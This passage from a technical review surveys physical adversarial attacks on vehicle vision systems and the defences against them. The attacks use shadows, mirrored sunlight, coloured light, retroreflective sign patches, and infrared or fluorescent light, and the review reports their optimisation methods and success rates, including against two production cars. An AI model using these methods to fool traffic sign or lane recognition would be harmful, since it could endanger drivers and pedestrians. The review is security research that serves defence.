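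The tracking defence uses a Kalman filter, which predicts each lane line's position from earlier frames and combines that prediction with the new measurement. A line that suddenly appears in the wrong place conflicts with the prediction, so the software can reject it. This was the best defence in the test, but it still failed to stop between 32% and 41.5% of the strips. Stricter tracking might stop more of them, but it could also react too slowly when a real lane splits or shifts around roadworks.

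One version of the abstract also describes a filter that evens out brightness and removes suspiciously bright features from shaded areas, and reports that it reduced the attack's success by 87%. The revised section on defences does not include this filter and reports that preprocessing gives only limited protection.

### Maps, other sensors and the weather

The experiments cover only driver-assistance systems that rely on a camera and a supervising driver. Mohajer Ansari and colleagues expect the attack to be less dangerous for more automated cars, which often carry detailed maps of lane width and road curvature. A car with such a map could reject a lane that runs straight into a playground. The team did not test this or train any detector on pictures with strips.

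They also left out sensor fusion, which combines the camera with other sensors. Lidar should be more useful here than for reading signs, because it measures how much of its own laser light a surface reflects. Many road markings reflect more of that light than asphalt does, and a strip of sunlight would not change the measurement.

The attacker also needs suitable weather. The team examined five years of sunlight records from five US cities and counted the times when the sun was strong enough and at the right angle for strips of at least 25 metres. The median share of daylight that met these conditions was between about 2% and 17%, depending on the city and the height of the occluder. In twelve hours of daylight, that would be about 16 minutes to two hours. The team assumed that the attacker already had a suitable place beside the road.

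## Reflected sunlight as a daytime attack

An attacker can use a mirror to brighten part of a sign with reflected sunlight, whereas a piece of cardboard can only shade it. Like a shadow, the reflected light requires no contact with the sign, and it works in daylight too bright for a projector.

### A mirror, a coloured sheet and a cut-out

In *RFLA*, published in 2023, Wang and colleagues used a mirror to reflect light onto an object. A coloured transparent sheet tinted the light, and a paper cut-out shaped it. As with shadows, they first used particle swarm optimization to search for a patch that would fool the model when added to a digital image.

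The search draws each shape on a circle. A line across the circle is defined by eight numbers: two for the circle's centre, one for its radius, one for the patch's opacity, three for its colour, and one for an angle. A triangle or rectangle needs a second angle, and a pentagon or hexagon needs a third. A triangular patch therefore has nine adjustable numbers, while a triangular shadow has six.

Wang and colleagues tried the attack on 200 pictures of stop signs from the LISA and GTSRB test sets, using a mask to keep the patch on the sign.

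| Shape | LISA-CNN success | GTSRB-CNN success |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 68.5% | 100% |
| Rectangle | 92.5% | 100% |
| Pentagon | 93.5% | 100% |
| Hexagon | 97.5% | 100% |

They suggest that shapes with more corners did better on LISA-CNN because those shapes cover more of the sign. The geometry supports this, since each triangle has a diameter of the circle as one side, and the rectangle adds the point on the circle opposite the third corner, which doubles the triangle's area.

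Reflected light fooled GTSRB-CNN more often than LISA-CNN, the reverse of the result with triangular shadows. This may be due to a real difference between light and shade, but Wang and colleagues trained their own copies of both networks and used only stop signs.

The physical test on six printed pictures used rectangles of light in eight colours, seven from coloured sheets and one plain white. The camera was two metres away. The attack's success rate was 81.25% in sunlight (39 of 48 photographs) and 87.5% by flashlight (42 of 48). A difference of three photographs is too small to show that a flashlight works better.

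The team also misled GTSRB-CNN with light on a stop sign, but they give examples rather than a success rate. The sunlight figure therefore applies to pictures on paper, not to road signs seen from a car. The team expects the attack to work poorly in fog and rain.

Targeted attacks remained impractical despite the extra freedom. One general classifier with 1,000 labels gave the attacker's chosen wrong label for only 17.8% to 22.7% of pictures, depending on the shape. Wang and colleagues suspect that a single-colour patch gives too little control, much the same problem that Zhong and colleagues had with shadows.

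### How added light differs from shade

The digital version of RFLA resembles paint more than light. It blends each pixel $x$ inside the shape with the chosen colour $c$:

$$x' = (1 - \alpha)\,x + \alpha\,c$$

The opacity $\alpha$ can be as high as 0.7, at which a pure blue patch lowers the red and green values of a white pixel from 250 to 75. Real blue light from a mirror would leave those values at 250 or above, because it only adds light. The digital success rates therefore include patches that no mirror could produce. For the physical test, the team restricted the search to colours they had recorded from real reflections.

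An extra experiment used white patches, which are closer to real light because blending with white can only brighten a pixel. White triangles fooled six general classifiers on an average of 95.1% of pictures, compared with 98.0% when the search could choose any colour, so brightness alone accounted for most of the effect. A random search for white triangles succeeded on 81.5%, which means many pictures had weak spots that were easy to find without a particle swarm.

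In the Retinex terms used earlier for shadows, a mirror adds illumination $E$ to the light $L$ already falling on the surface:

$$I_{\text{reflected}} = (L + E) \cdot R$$

$E$ can be different for red, green and blue light. White paint takes on the colour of the added light because it reflects all three, while red paint hardly changes under blue light. A shadow dims all three by similar amounts, so it cannot turn a white sign yellow. The ability to change a sign's colour could matter for signs that differ in colour as well as in their symbols.

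Added light can also exceed what the camera can record. On a sign already in full sun, a flat mirror can roughly double the light. If the camera records a white background at 80% of its maximum and black digits at 5%, the ratio between them is 16 to 1. With twice the light, the digits rise to 10% but the background stops at 100%, so the ratio falls to 10 to 1. A shadow would darken both by the same factor and leave the ratio at 16 to 1.

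A mirror changes the brightness of a sunlit sign less than a strong shadow does. A mirror that doubles the light on a medium grey surface raises its lightness from 50 to about 67 out of 100 by the OpenCV formula, while a shadow with $k = 0.43$ lowers it to 21.5.

### A simulator that learns how light looks

For their 2024 attack, Hsiao and colleagues simulated natural light with a trained network, because changing the lightness alone had not looked realistic. The network $G$ takes a picture $x$ and a mask $M$ marking the lit area, and calculates how much each pixel should change:

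$$x_{\text{sim}} = x + G(x, M)$$

Training adjusts the network until its output is as close as possible to example pictures of lit signs. For the digital tests, the team made these examples by hand. They chose four pictures of each sign type, worked out a lightness or colour adjustment that looked natural on each, and applied it at 100 random positions and sizes. The simulator's realism was therefore limited by their judgement of what looked natural. For tests on real signs, they refined the simulator with a 20-second video of light moving over each sign.

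The light patch is a circle, described by the row and column of its centre and by its radius. The search uses ZOO, the slope-estimating method that failed for shadows, and moves the circle in the direction that increases the classifier's error fastest. For the centre $(m, n)$, the update is

$$(m, n) \leftarrow (m, n) + \gamma\,\frac{(\delta_m, \delta_n)}{\|(\delta_m, \delta_n)\|_2}$$

where $\delta_m$ and $\delta_n$ are the estimated slopes and $\gamma$ is the step length. With slopes of 0.3 and 0.4 and a step of 5 pixels, the centre moves 3 pixels down and 4 across. If the slopes are nearly zero, the search restarts from a random position. ZOO did slightly worse than a particle swarm at first, but better as the number of queries grew.

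The table gives the results for daytime pictures. Each dataset has two classifiers, one with the design of Eykholt and colleagues and one newer.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Success, 120 queries | Success, 400 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, older design | 91.5% | 65.1% | 75.2% |
| GTSRB, newer design | 98.5% | 60.9% | 71.9% |
| LISA, older design | 99.9% | 82.2% | 86.5% |
| LISA, newer design | 99.9% | 73.0% | 76.5% |

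Hsiao and colleagues report a success rate above 70% on all digital datasets. In daylight, the attack exceeds 70% on all four classifiers only at 400 queries. At 120 queries, the number they recommend for efficiency, it falls short of 70% on both GTSRB classifiers.

They also compared shapes at 120 queries, using 100 pictures from each dataset. Circles succeeded on 81.3% of GTSRB pictures and 63.2% of LISA pictures, while triangles succeeded on 68.8% and 29.5%. A longer search might have reversed the order, so these results do not show that triangles are less harmful. Each additional number to adjust uses up queries, and even ellipses, which include all circles, succeeded on only 50.5% of LISA pictures.

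Outdoors, the team used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto four signs in use on their campus, and the classifier misclassified all four. This is better evidence about real signs than the RFLA test, which used printed pictures, but it included few signs and did not test an approaching car.

### Catoptric light

In *Adversarial Catoptric Light*, Hu and Shi (2022) used coloured lamps, although "catoptric" means reflected, and presented their attack as a night-time complement to shadows. A genetic algorithm chooses the position, colour and intensity of a patch of light. In physical tests, the attack succeeded on all 30 indoor samples and on 83.5% of 103 outdoor samples with street signs.

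In their digital test of 27 colours, magenta did best, fooling a general classifier on 96.6% of pictures, and black did worst, at 73.9%. Black light does not exist, but if their simulation blends colours as RFLA does, a black patch multiplies every pixel it covers by the same fraction, as a simple shadow does. The test would then show that darkening was the weakest of the 27 options on that classifier, although many of the other colours would also have acted partly as paint rather than light.

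### Shadows and reflected light on the same models

Success rates from separate papers are weak evidence of whether light or shadow attacks work better, because the papers use different networks, images and query limits. Two papers from 2025 each tested both kinds of attack on the same models, as baselines for a new attack.

*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) compares the shadow attack with RFLA on eight sign classifiers. Five are convolutional networks, and three (ViT-B, Swin-B and MaxViT-T) are transformers. Each design was trained twice, once on a mixed set of 14 sign types and once on GTSRB-HQ, a selection of high-quality GTSRB pictures with 10 sign types.

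*When Lighting Deceives* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) compares the shadow attack with the natural light attack of Hsiao and colleagues on four versions of CLIP, a vision-language model that matches a picture to the most similar text label. The comparison used 300 photographs of everyday scenes from COCO, a standard dataset.

The table gives the percentage of pictures each model misclassified. "Reflected light" means RFLA for the sign classifiers and the natural light attack for CLIP.

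| Pictures | Model | No attack | Shadow | Reflected light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed signs | ResNet-18 | 3.5 | 73.7 | 90.9 |
| Mixed signs | ResNet-50 | 2.2 | 70.9 | 83.6 |
| Mixed signs | DenseNet-121 | 13.3 | 89.6 | 95.9 |
| Mixed signs | EfficientNet-B7 | 9.3 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| Mixed signs | MobileNet | 5.5 | 87.6 | 85.1 |
| Mixed signs | ViT-B | 8.6 | 82.3 | 71.2 |
| Mixed signs | Swin-B | 17.4 | 62.4 | 81.1 |
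| Mixed signs | MaxViT-T | 17.4 | 90.4 | 89.9 |
| GTSRB-HQ | ResNet-18 | 0.3 | 52.8 | 87.4 |
| GTSRB-HQ | ResNet-50 | 1.6 | 85.4 | 89.6 |
| GTSRB-HQ | DenseNet-121 | 4.5 | 71.2 | 92.9 |
| GTSRB-HQ | EfficientNet-B7 | 3.6 | 74.4 | 90.3 |
| GTSRB-HQ | MobileNet | 0.0 | 73.1 | 90.6 |
| GTSRB-HQ | ViT-B | 0.3 | 61.2 | 83.5 |
| GTSRB-HQ | Swin-B | 13.3 | 93.5 | 70.9 |
| GTSRB-HQ | MaxViT-T | 7.1 | 76.1 | 77.7 |
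| COCO | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| COCO | Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 2 | 18 | 3 |
| COCO | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| COCO | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 7 | 21 | 7 |

On signs, RFLA did better than the shadow attack in 11 of the 16 comparisons, did worse in four and tied in one. Its average success rate was 86.5% on the mixed signs and 85.4% on GTSRB-HQ, compared with 81.4% and 73.5% for shadows. Nearly all of this lead comes from the convolutional networks, where it averages 7 percentage points on the mixed signs and 19 on GTSRB-HQ. On the transformers, the lead is about 2 points on the mixed signs and less than 1 on GTSRB-HQ.

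Those averages are small, but individual transformers differed widely. Swin-B was far more vulnerable to light on the mixed signs and to shadows on GTSRB-HQ, while the reverse was true of ViT-B. A network's design therefore does not determine which attack works better on it. The tests were also digital, so RFLA could use colours that a mirror cannot produce, and its advantage might be smaller with real sunlight.

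On CLIP, shadows did more damage and natural light had almost no effect. A likely reason is that Hsiao and colleagues developed their light simulator for close-up pictures of road signs. Liu and colleagues changed the target model but otherwise kept the original setup, which may work poorly on photographs of whole scenes.

Another light attack on the same 300 photographs suggests that CLIP has no general resistance to added light. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, a coloured triangle with a radius of up to a fifth of the picture's shorter side made the four models misread 64% to 89% of the pictures. This attack also blends in colours digitally, and its physical version used a flashlight instead of the sun. The paper's figures for shadows and natural light are identical to those of Liu and colleagues, so they are not a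 second measurement.

Khan and colleagues also tested shadows and light patches on the same classifiers, but only digitally, so their study cannot show how sunlight from a mirror would compare with a real shadow on the same sign.

### Attacks on a model the attacker cannot query

*Adversarial Wear and Tear* also includes a kind of transfer test that the original shadow experiments lacked, using each of eight networks in turn as the source and the other seven as targets. Averaged over all pairs, shadows caused errors on 32.8% of the mixed signs and 22.0% of the GTSRB-HQ pictures, while RFLA caused errors on 37.6% and 25.3%. These rates are far below those for direct attacks, and some of the errors would probably have occurred without any attack.

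RFLA's lead on the mixed signs comes from patches found on the two ResNets. With the other six networks as sources, RFLA averages 33.1% and shadows average 33.5%. An attacker who cannot query the target would therefore gain little by using reflected light instead of shadows, at least in these digital tests.

### Which looks more natural

Success rates do not show which kind of patch people would be more likely to notice. In the same paper, 32 people rated the realism of pictures of signs from 1 to 5, though none of the pictures showed reflected light. Unaltered signs scored 4.17 on average, signs with laser beams 2.17 and signs with shadows 1.66. These ratings are evidence against the claim that adversarial shadows look ordinary, although the viewers had unlimited time and the shadows were simulated.

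Liu and colleagues compared natural light with shadows, but used the AI model GPT-4o as the judge. On a four-point scale, the original pictures averaged 3.65, the natural light pictures 2.07 to 2.32, and the shadow pictures 1.78 to 2.11. The light pictures scored slightly higher than the shadow pictures in all four sets, but light had also changed far fewer of CLIP's answers.

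## Headlight reflections at night, compared with shadows by day

Attacks that use shadows or mirrors need sunlight. At night, a car's camera sees a road sign mainly by the light of the car's headlights. An attacker can exploit this with a patch that matches the sign's colour by day but reflects headlights brightly at night. Unlike a shadow or mirror attack, this requires touching the sign, and the patch stays there afterwards.

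Shadow attacks work poorly at night under headlights. An object between a headlight and a sign shades part of the sign, but because the camera is close to the headlight, the object also blocks the camera's view of most of the shaded part. The flashlight in Zhong and colleagues' stairwell produced visible shadows only because it was in a different position from the camera.

### Why signs shine back at headlights

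Paper and plaster scatter light weakly in every direction, while a mirror reflects it strongly at the opposite angle. A retroreflective surface sends most of the light back towards its source, even when it arrives at a slant. In the work-in-progress paper *WIP*, Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2024) note that such material is used mainly for traffic signs.

Road signs need retroreflective sheeting because light from a headlight has to return to the car. A mirror-like sign would usually reflect the beam past the car, and a matt sign would scatter it so widely that little of it reached the driver. The sheeting contains tiny glass beads or prisms that send the light back towards the headlights, and the driver's eyes and the camera are close enough to the headlights to receive it.

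In their full study a year later, Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Trapped by Their Own Light*, describe the strength of the effect with the formula

$$r = \frac{\pi R'}{\cos\beta\,\cos\upsilon}$$

Here $r$ is the ratio of the surface's brightness to that of an ideal white matt surface under the same light. $R'$ is the retroreflection coefficient, which manufacturers publish. The angles $\beta$ and $\upsilon$ are those of the incoming light and the line of sight, measured from the perpendicular to the surface. If $R'$ is 100 candelas per lux per square metre, a plausible value for white sheeting, a sign that directly faces the car looks about 314 times as bright as the ideal matt surface.

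The returned light spreads over a narrow cone, so $R'$ is high only when the camera is close to the line between the headlight and the sign. If the camera sits 60 centimetres above the headlights, the two are 0.7 degrees apart when seen from a sign 50 metres away, and 2.3 degrees apart at 15 metres. Typical sheeting returns a much smaller share of the light at the larger angle.

### A patch that changes colour at night

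In sunlight, a retroreflective patch sends light back towards the sun and looks like ordinary coloured film. Tsuruoka and colleagues measured four red materials, all of which appeared dark red on camera under indoor light. One had RGB values of 94, 36 and 18 under that light, but 255, 255 and 254, almost pure white, under a headlight.

A red film should return mostly red light, so the image was probably overexposed. Once the red channel reaches its maximum, any further light raises only green and blue. The sign around the patch also reflects light, so the patch stands out only if its reflection is noticeably brighter than the sign's or a different colour.

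The attack works out where on the sign such a change would do the most damage:

1. Photograph a sample of the material under a headlight, with the camera and headlight that the target car uses.
2. Adjust a simulated material in Blender, a 3D graphics program, until it matches the photographs.
3. Render the sign with a candidate patch twice, once in daylight and once under headlights.
4. Send both pictures to a sign-recognition model and read its score for the correct sign.
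5. Use the scores so far to choose the next patch, and return to step 3.

Blender can simulate matt and mirror-like surfaces but has no retroreflective one. The team's workaround is an imaginary mirror at each point of the patch that always turns to face the incoming light, so the light goes back the way it came. The value $r$ sets the strength of the reflection. A second setting, the tint, gives its colour:

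$$(X, Y, Z) = N \sum_{\lambda} S(\lambda)\,R(\lambda)\,\big(\bar{x}(\lambda),\, \bar{y}(\lambda),\, \bar{z}(\lambda)\big)$$

$S(\lambda)$ is the headlight's output at each wavelength $\lambda$, and $R(\lambda)$ is the fraction that the material reflects. The three functions with bars convert the reflected light into the standard coordinates of human colour vision, and $N$ fixes the scale. A third setting, roughness, controls how much the reflection spreads. Roughness is hard to measure directly, so the team chose the value that brought the simulated colour closest to the photographed one.

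The new simulation is more careful than the 2024 version, which assumed that every patch reflects pure white, and it produced more effective patches in seven of eight comparisons. The paper's text reports a gain of 20 to 50 percentage points for the two lower-grade materials, but its results show 10 to 50.

The model handles distance less well. Tsuruoka and colleagues calculate that $r$ changes by less than 2% between 15 and 50 metres and treat it as constant. But they hold $R'$ fixed, which ignores how the angle between headlight and camera grows as the car approaches. The simulation may therefore make the patch too bright at close range.

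### Searching for a patch that fails only at night

A candidate patch is a rectangle with four adjustable numbers: its horizontal and vertical position, its width $W$ and its height $H$. With the equal weights that the team settled on, the search looks for

$$\min_{x_p,\,y_p,\,W,\,H} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[f_{\text{true}}(X_{\text{night}}) - f_{\text{true}}(X_{\text{day}})\big]$$

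subject to a limit on the patch's area. $X_{\text{night}}$ and $X_{\text{day}}$ are the two rendered pictures, and $f_{\text{true}}$ is the model's score for the correct sign. As in the shadow attack, the search averages over random changes $t$, in this case to lighting and camera angle.

Suppose one patch lowers the correct sign's score to 0.10 at night and 0.60 by day. Its total, the night score minus the day score, is −0.50. Another patch leaves the scores at 0.20 and 0.95, for a total of −0.75. The search picks the second patch, which has the lower total because cars would still read the sign correctly by day.

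Tsuruoka and colleagues call the daytime term a stealth loss, but it measures only whether the model still recognises the sign. How noticeable a patch is to a person depends on the colour match, which the simulation enforces separately by giving each patch the colour of the area it covers.

The team searches for patches with the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, a black-box method like the particle swarm in the shadow attack. It divides the patches tried so far into a better and a worse group and estimates how each group is distributed. It then picks a patch that would be common in the better group and rare in the worse one. The reflection attack is untargeted, so the team counts any wrong label or missed sign as a success.

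The team also tried square patches of random size and position, a baseline that the original shadow experiments lacked. On a 65 mph speed limit sign, random patches fooled the models at most 23% of the time, while patches chosen by the search succeeded 80% to 100% of the time.

On stop signs, four of the six models failed at least 90% of the time. One detector, trained on the Mapillary dataset, almost never failed. Another, trained on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, never failed with smaller patches but failed 68% of the time when the search could use larger ones.

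On two other detectors, raising the area limit lowered the success rate from 100% to 90%. The higher limit allows every patch that the lower one did, so the search evidently missed better patches.

Some patches also worked on models other than the one used to find them. Between two detectors trained on the same data, patches for the speed limit sign transferred every time, but success on the stop sign fell from 90% to 55%. For classifiers, the published transfer rates on the speed limit sign range from 40% to 95% across the 12 pairs of different networks. Half are below 90%, although the paper describes them as consistently above 90%.

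### Driving towards the sign

For the moving tests, Tsuruoka and colleagues put a camera on the dashboard of a Toyota Yaris and drove towards a patched sign from 50 metres away, at 5, 15 and 25 km/h. They ran the videos through two research models, the detector YOLOv5 and a small classifier that received cropped pictures of the sign. The table gives the percentage of frames, combined over five runs, in which each model misread or missed the stop sign.

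| Model | Speed (km/h) | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m | 30–35 m | 35–40 m | 40–45 m | 45–50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 5 | 61.7 | 72.2 | 76.4 | 99.8 | 94.7 | 97.3 | 100 |
| Detector | 15 | 73.5 | 51.4 | 64.5 | 73.0 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Detector | 25 | 44.5 | 91.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Classifier | 5 | 55.6 | 60.9 | 70.1 | 67.1 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 94.9 |
| Classifier | 15 | 78.2 | 75.9 | 98.3 | 100 | 98.1 | 96.4 | 94.7 |
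| Classifier | 25 | 28.0 | 60.8 | 95.6 | 90.2 | 93.6 | 87.2 | 89.0 |

The speed limit sign was easier to attack. Both models got it wrong in at least 96.2% of frames at every distance and speed.

The abstract reports a success rate of at least 93.4% at 35 metres. That figure also holds at longer distances when the car travels at 5 or 15 km/h. At 25 km/h, however, the classifier's error rate on the stop sign dropped to between 87% and 89% beyond 40 metres. The paper's statement that success exceeded 93% regardless of speed is therefore slightly too strong.

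The attack on the stop sign weakened as the car came closer. Tsuruoka and colleagues attribute this to steep angles, which reduce the light that reaches the patch. The narrow cone of returned light probably also contributes. In a stationary test at 15 metres, the attack on the stop-sign classifier succeeded 45% of the time when the camera was 25 centimetres above the headlight, and never succeeded at 50 centimetres. The detector still failed every time at both heights, so some of the patch's light must have reached the camera.

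Late recognition helps only if the car is moving slowly enough to stop in time. With a one-second delay before firm braking, a car needs about 12 metres to stop from 25 km/h and about 33 metres from 50 km/h. A car that recognised the sign only in the last 20 metres could still have stopped in time at the highest speed tested, but not at ordinary urban speeds, which the team did not test for safety reasons.

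The paper reports no matching drives past a clean sign for these two models, and a detector may miss a distant sign at night even without a patch. In the 2024 experiments, Tsuruoka and colleagues found that an older detector missed the patched stop sign in 90% of pictures at 5 metres and 50% at 7 metres. It also missed the clean sign in 15% and 45% of pictures at those distances, so the patch made little difference at 7 metres. The newer models recognised both clean signs every time in a stationary test at 15 metres, but that test didn't cover longer distances.

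### Two production cars

The tests on commercial systems included clean signs. Tsuruoka and colleagues tested the built-in sign recognition of a 2024 Toyota Yaris and a 2024 Nissan e-Note on a Japanese 30 km/h speed limit sign. Both cars display a result only after passing the sign, so each run counts as one success or failure.

| Car | Clean sign recognised | Patched sign recognised | Success rate of the attack |
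|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Yaris | 19 of 20 runs | 8 of 20 runs | 60% |
| Nissan e-Note | 18 of 20 runs | 5 of 20 runs | 75% |

The difference between clean and patched signs is far too large to be due to chance, but the exact rates are less certain because there were few runs. The true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81% for the Yaris and from 51% to 91% for the e-Note, so the results do not show that one car is more vulnerable than the other.

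The two cars also made different errors in the paper's illustrated examples. The Yaris missed the sign and kept displaying the previous limit of 50 km/h, while the e-Note displayed 60. Either error could lead a driver or a speed-control system to go too fast, but the attacker could not control which one occurred.

The team suggests that the production systems did better than the research models because they store a detected sign for a short time. A few correct frames may therefore be enough. The cars drove at only 5 km/h, which gave their software about 36 seconds to read the sign over the 50-metre approach. At 50 km/h it would have had less than four seconds. The effect of speed on the success rate is hard to predict, because a faster approach gives the software fewer chances to read the sign but also means the patch has to work in fewer frames.

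### What viewers thought of the patches

Tsuruoka and colleagues recruited 50 people online to rate pictures of stop signs from 1 (very natural) to 5 (very unnatural), and kept the answers of the 37 who passed an attention check. The pictures showed clean signs, signs with retroreflective patches and signs with two older kinds of sticker, by day and at night.

| Sign | All pictures | Driver's view at night, 20 m |
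|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.81 | 1.76 |
| Retroreflective patch designed for the detector | 1.94 | 2.21 |
| Retroreflective patch designed for the classifier | 2.04 | 2.82 |
| Sticker attack of Eykholt and colleagues | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Second sticker attack | 4.19 | 3.97 |

The paper's abstract gives the improvement over earlier patches as at least 1.9%, which must be a mistake for 1.9 times, since 3.69 divided by 1.94 is 1.90. Even the corrected figure holds only for the patch designed for the detector, because the ratio for the other patch is 1.8. A ratio also means little on a scale that starts at 1, so the difference is more informative. The patches scored within a quarter of a point of clean signs on average, and the stickers scored about two points worse.

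The least favourable case for the attacker, which is lost in the averages, is the driver's view at night from 20 metres away. Both patches looked less natural there than the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, which were almost invisible in the dark. The patch has to work in these conditions, but the driver can also see the bright reflection that misleads the camera.

Even so, the ratings for these patches were much closer to those for clean signs than the ratings for simulated shadows were in *Adversarial Wear and Tear*. The two studies used different pictures and questions, so their scores can't be compared directly, and neither tested whether people notice the patches or shadows while driving.

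### Blocking the reflection with two filters

Tsuruoka and colleagues also propose a defence that uses two polarising filters, one on the headlight and another, turned by 90 degrees, on the camera. Light from a headlight vibrates in all directions across the beam, and a polarising filter lets through only one of them. A retroreflective patch returns the filtered light with its polarisation unchanged, so the camera's filter blocks it, but a matt surface scrambles the polarisation, so part of its light gets through.

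In a stationary test at 15 metres, the filters stopped every attack on the stop sign. On the speed limit sign, they stopped every attack on the detector but only 75% of those on the classifier, hence the "at least 75%" in the abstract. Both models still recognised every clean sign.

The explanation assumes that the sign's surface behaves like a matt one, but road signs are retroreflective too. If the sheeting preserves polarisation as the patch does, the filters also remove much of the light that makes a sign readable from far away. The result shows that enough light remained at 15 metres, but the team did not report a test at 35 or 50 metres, where a car has to start reading the sign.

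The filters also dim light scattered from matt surfaces. An ideal filter on the headlight blocks half the light, and the camera's filter blocks half of what scatters back, which leaves a quarter. Tsuruoka and colleagues suggest brighter headlights to compensate. A cheaper version with a filter only on the camera had no effect on attacks against the speed limit sign. On the stop sign, it stopped nearly all attacks for one model but only 11% for the other.

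The team tried one software defence, PatchCleanser, which hides parts of the picture in turn and checks whether the answer stays the same. It stopped none of the attacks and made the classifier misread clean stop signs, probably because every part of a sign carries information. The filters performed far better, but the team did not test patches designed to get past them.

### From full sun to darkness

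Headlight attacks can work before dark. Tsuruoka and colleagues measured how often the detector failed as evening fell. The attack on the stop sign succeeded 41.5% of the time at 1,170 lux, 85.9% at 900 lux and 100% at 530 lux, about ten minutes before sunset. On the speed limit sign it succeeded more than 90% of the time at up to 4,000 lux.

The paper concludes that the attack also threatens cars in tunnels, car parks and rain, and gives about 100 lux as typical of overcast or rainy weather. That is the light level of a very dark day. Ordinary overcast daylight is usually above 1,000 lux, and at that level the attack on the stop sign lost much of its effect.

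Projected colours fade much sooner. In *SwitchPatch*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) put a printed patch on a stop sign that causes one detection error under green light and a different one under orange light. By their main measure, the attack succeeds only if the detector recognises the sign without coloured light and makes the intended error under each colour.

| Time | Sign recognised without coloured light | Wrong label under one colour | Sign missed under the other | All three |
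|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 pm | 97.4% | 1.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% |
| About 5 pm | 83.8% | 58.8% | 96.7% | 48.7% |
| About 8 pm | 7.0% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 3.6% |

In the afternoon, sunlight washed out the projected colour and the attack almost never worked. At 8 pm the coloured light still misled the detector, but the combined figure was low because the detector could barely detect the sign even without that light. A car's headlights would have lit the sign, so the night result is weak evidence of how the attack would work on a road.

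Attacks that shine ultraviolet light on fluorescent ink have a similar limit when they aim to hide a real sign. *The Fluorescent Veil* reports that the ink made models miss or misread signs more than 80% of the time at night, but attacks meant to hide a sign performed poorly above 2,000 lux. Using the ink to create a false sign worked even in clear daylight.

Near-infrared attacks use their own light, which people cannot see. Many car cameras have no filter against this light and record it as red or purple. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) projected near-infrared patterns onto signs and could choose which wrong label the sign received, which the shadow attack could not do. In videos from a car moving at 10 or 30 km/h, these targeted attacks succeeded in 84.5% to 99.4% of frames. Headlights made no significant difference,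 but daylight weakened the attacks. In simulation, the success rate for making German speed limit signs read as the lowest limit fell from 96.1% at 10 lux to 41.1% at 4,000 lux. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) instead placed a spinning infrared display in front of the sign. It cannot work in bright daylight, when the camera's exposure is too short to capture a full turn. At night, under headlights adjusted to the UN standard, a full circle of infrared light fooled two research networks in 73% to 100% of frames. The team tested 12 models in total, but no production car. An infrared filter on the camera would counter both attacks, though it would also reduce how much the camera captures in low light.

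Attacks can also be less effective at night. In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, printed patterns on a speed limit sign caused a detector to mislabel it in 90.5% of frames during a sunny drive. At night, from 15 to 20 metres and roughly straight ahead, the rate fell below 60% because strong reflections from the sign covered the pattern. Patterns meant to make the detector report a sign that was not there worked best in the dark at 10 to 20 metres, so reflections do not weaken every printed attack.

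### Day and night side by side

*Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) groups infrared spots, laser lines, shadows and projected patterns as "light patches" and gives one formula for all of them, which finds the change to the picture that most increases the model's error, with a penalty for the size of the change. This is reasonable for designing a defence that uses only the picture, but the practical differences between these attacks matter more to an attacker or a car maker.

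| | Daytime shadow | Reflected sunlight | Headlight reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | The sun, partly blocked | The sun, by way of a mirror | The target car's headlights |
| Contact with the sign | No | No | Yes, and the patch stays on it |
| When the attack is active | In sunshine, sometimes for only a few minutes | In sunshine, while the mirror points at the sign | At night and dusk, and for some signs in weak daylight |
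| What a person sees | A dark shape | A bright shape, sometimes coloured | A patch in the sign's colour by day, and a bright one from the driver's seat at night |
| Control over the wrong label | None, but the search can make one error more stable | Very little | None |
| What stops it | Cloud, or the sun's movement | Cloud, fog or rain | Strong daylight, removal of the patch and, in most tests, two polarising filters |
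| Strongest system tested | For signs, a research classifier; for strips of light on a road, a full-size car with openpilot | Research classifiers, on real outdoor signs | Sign recognition in two 2024 production cars |

The success rates are not directly comparable because they measure different things. Zhong and colleagues' outdoor shadow succeeded against a small research network in 100% of the frames from one video. The attack on the Yaris succeeded against a complete commercial system in 60% of 20 separate drives past a sign, so it is stronger evidence of a danger to real cars despite its lower rate.

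An attack that succeeds in most frames can still fail over a whole drive, depending on how the software combines the frames. At 5 km/h, a car takes about 25 seconds to go from 50 to 15 metres from the sign, which gives 756 frames at 30 frames per second. If an attack succeeds in 93.4% of them, the software still reads the sign correctly in about 50. A system that needs only a few correct readings would recognise the sign on every drive, while one that takes a majority vote might never recognise it.

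The models also differ in accuracy on clean signs. Zhong and colleagues attacked classifiers that were at least 99% accurate. The classifier in the retroreflective driving tests was 81% accurate on its own test data, so some of its errors may have little to do with the patch. A fair comparison would need the same signs, camera and recognition system by day and by night. It would also need tests with clean signs, ordinary shadows and randomly placed patches.

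## Defences against shadow attacks

Polarising filters can block a headlight's reflection, but they can't remove a shadow, because a shadow adds no light. Most defences against shadows therefore change the classifier, clean up the image or use other images of the same sign.

### Training on random shadows

The most common way to make a network more robust is adversarial training. In each pass through the training pictures, the developer attacks every picture and trains the network to label the result correctly. For shadows, this means finding the network weights $\theta$ that solve

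$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\mathcal{V}} \; J\big(f_\theta(\mathcal{S}(x, \mathcal{P}_{\mathcal{V}}, \mathcal{M}, k)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

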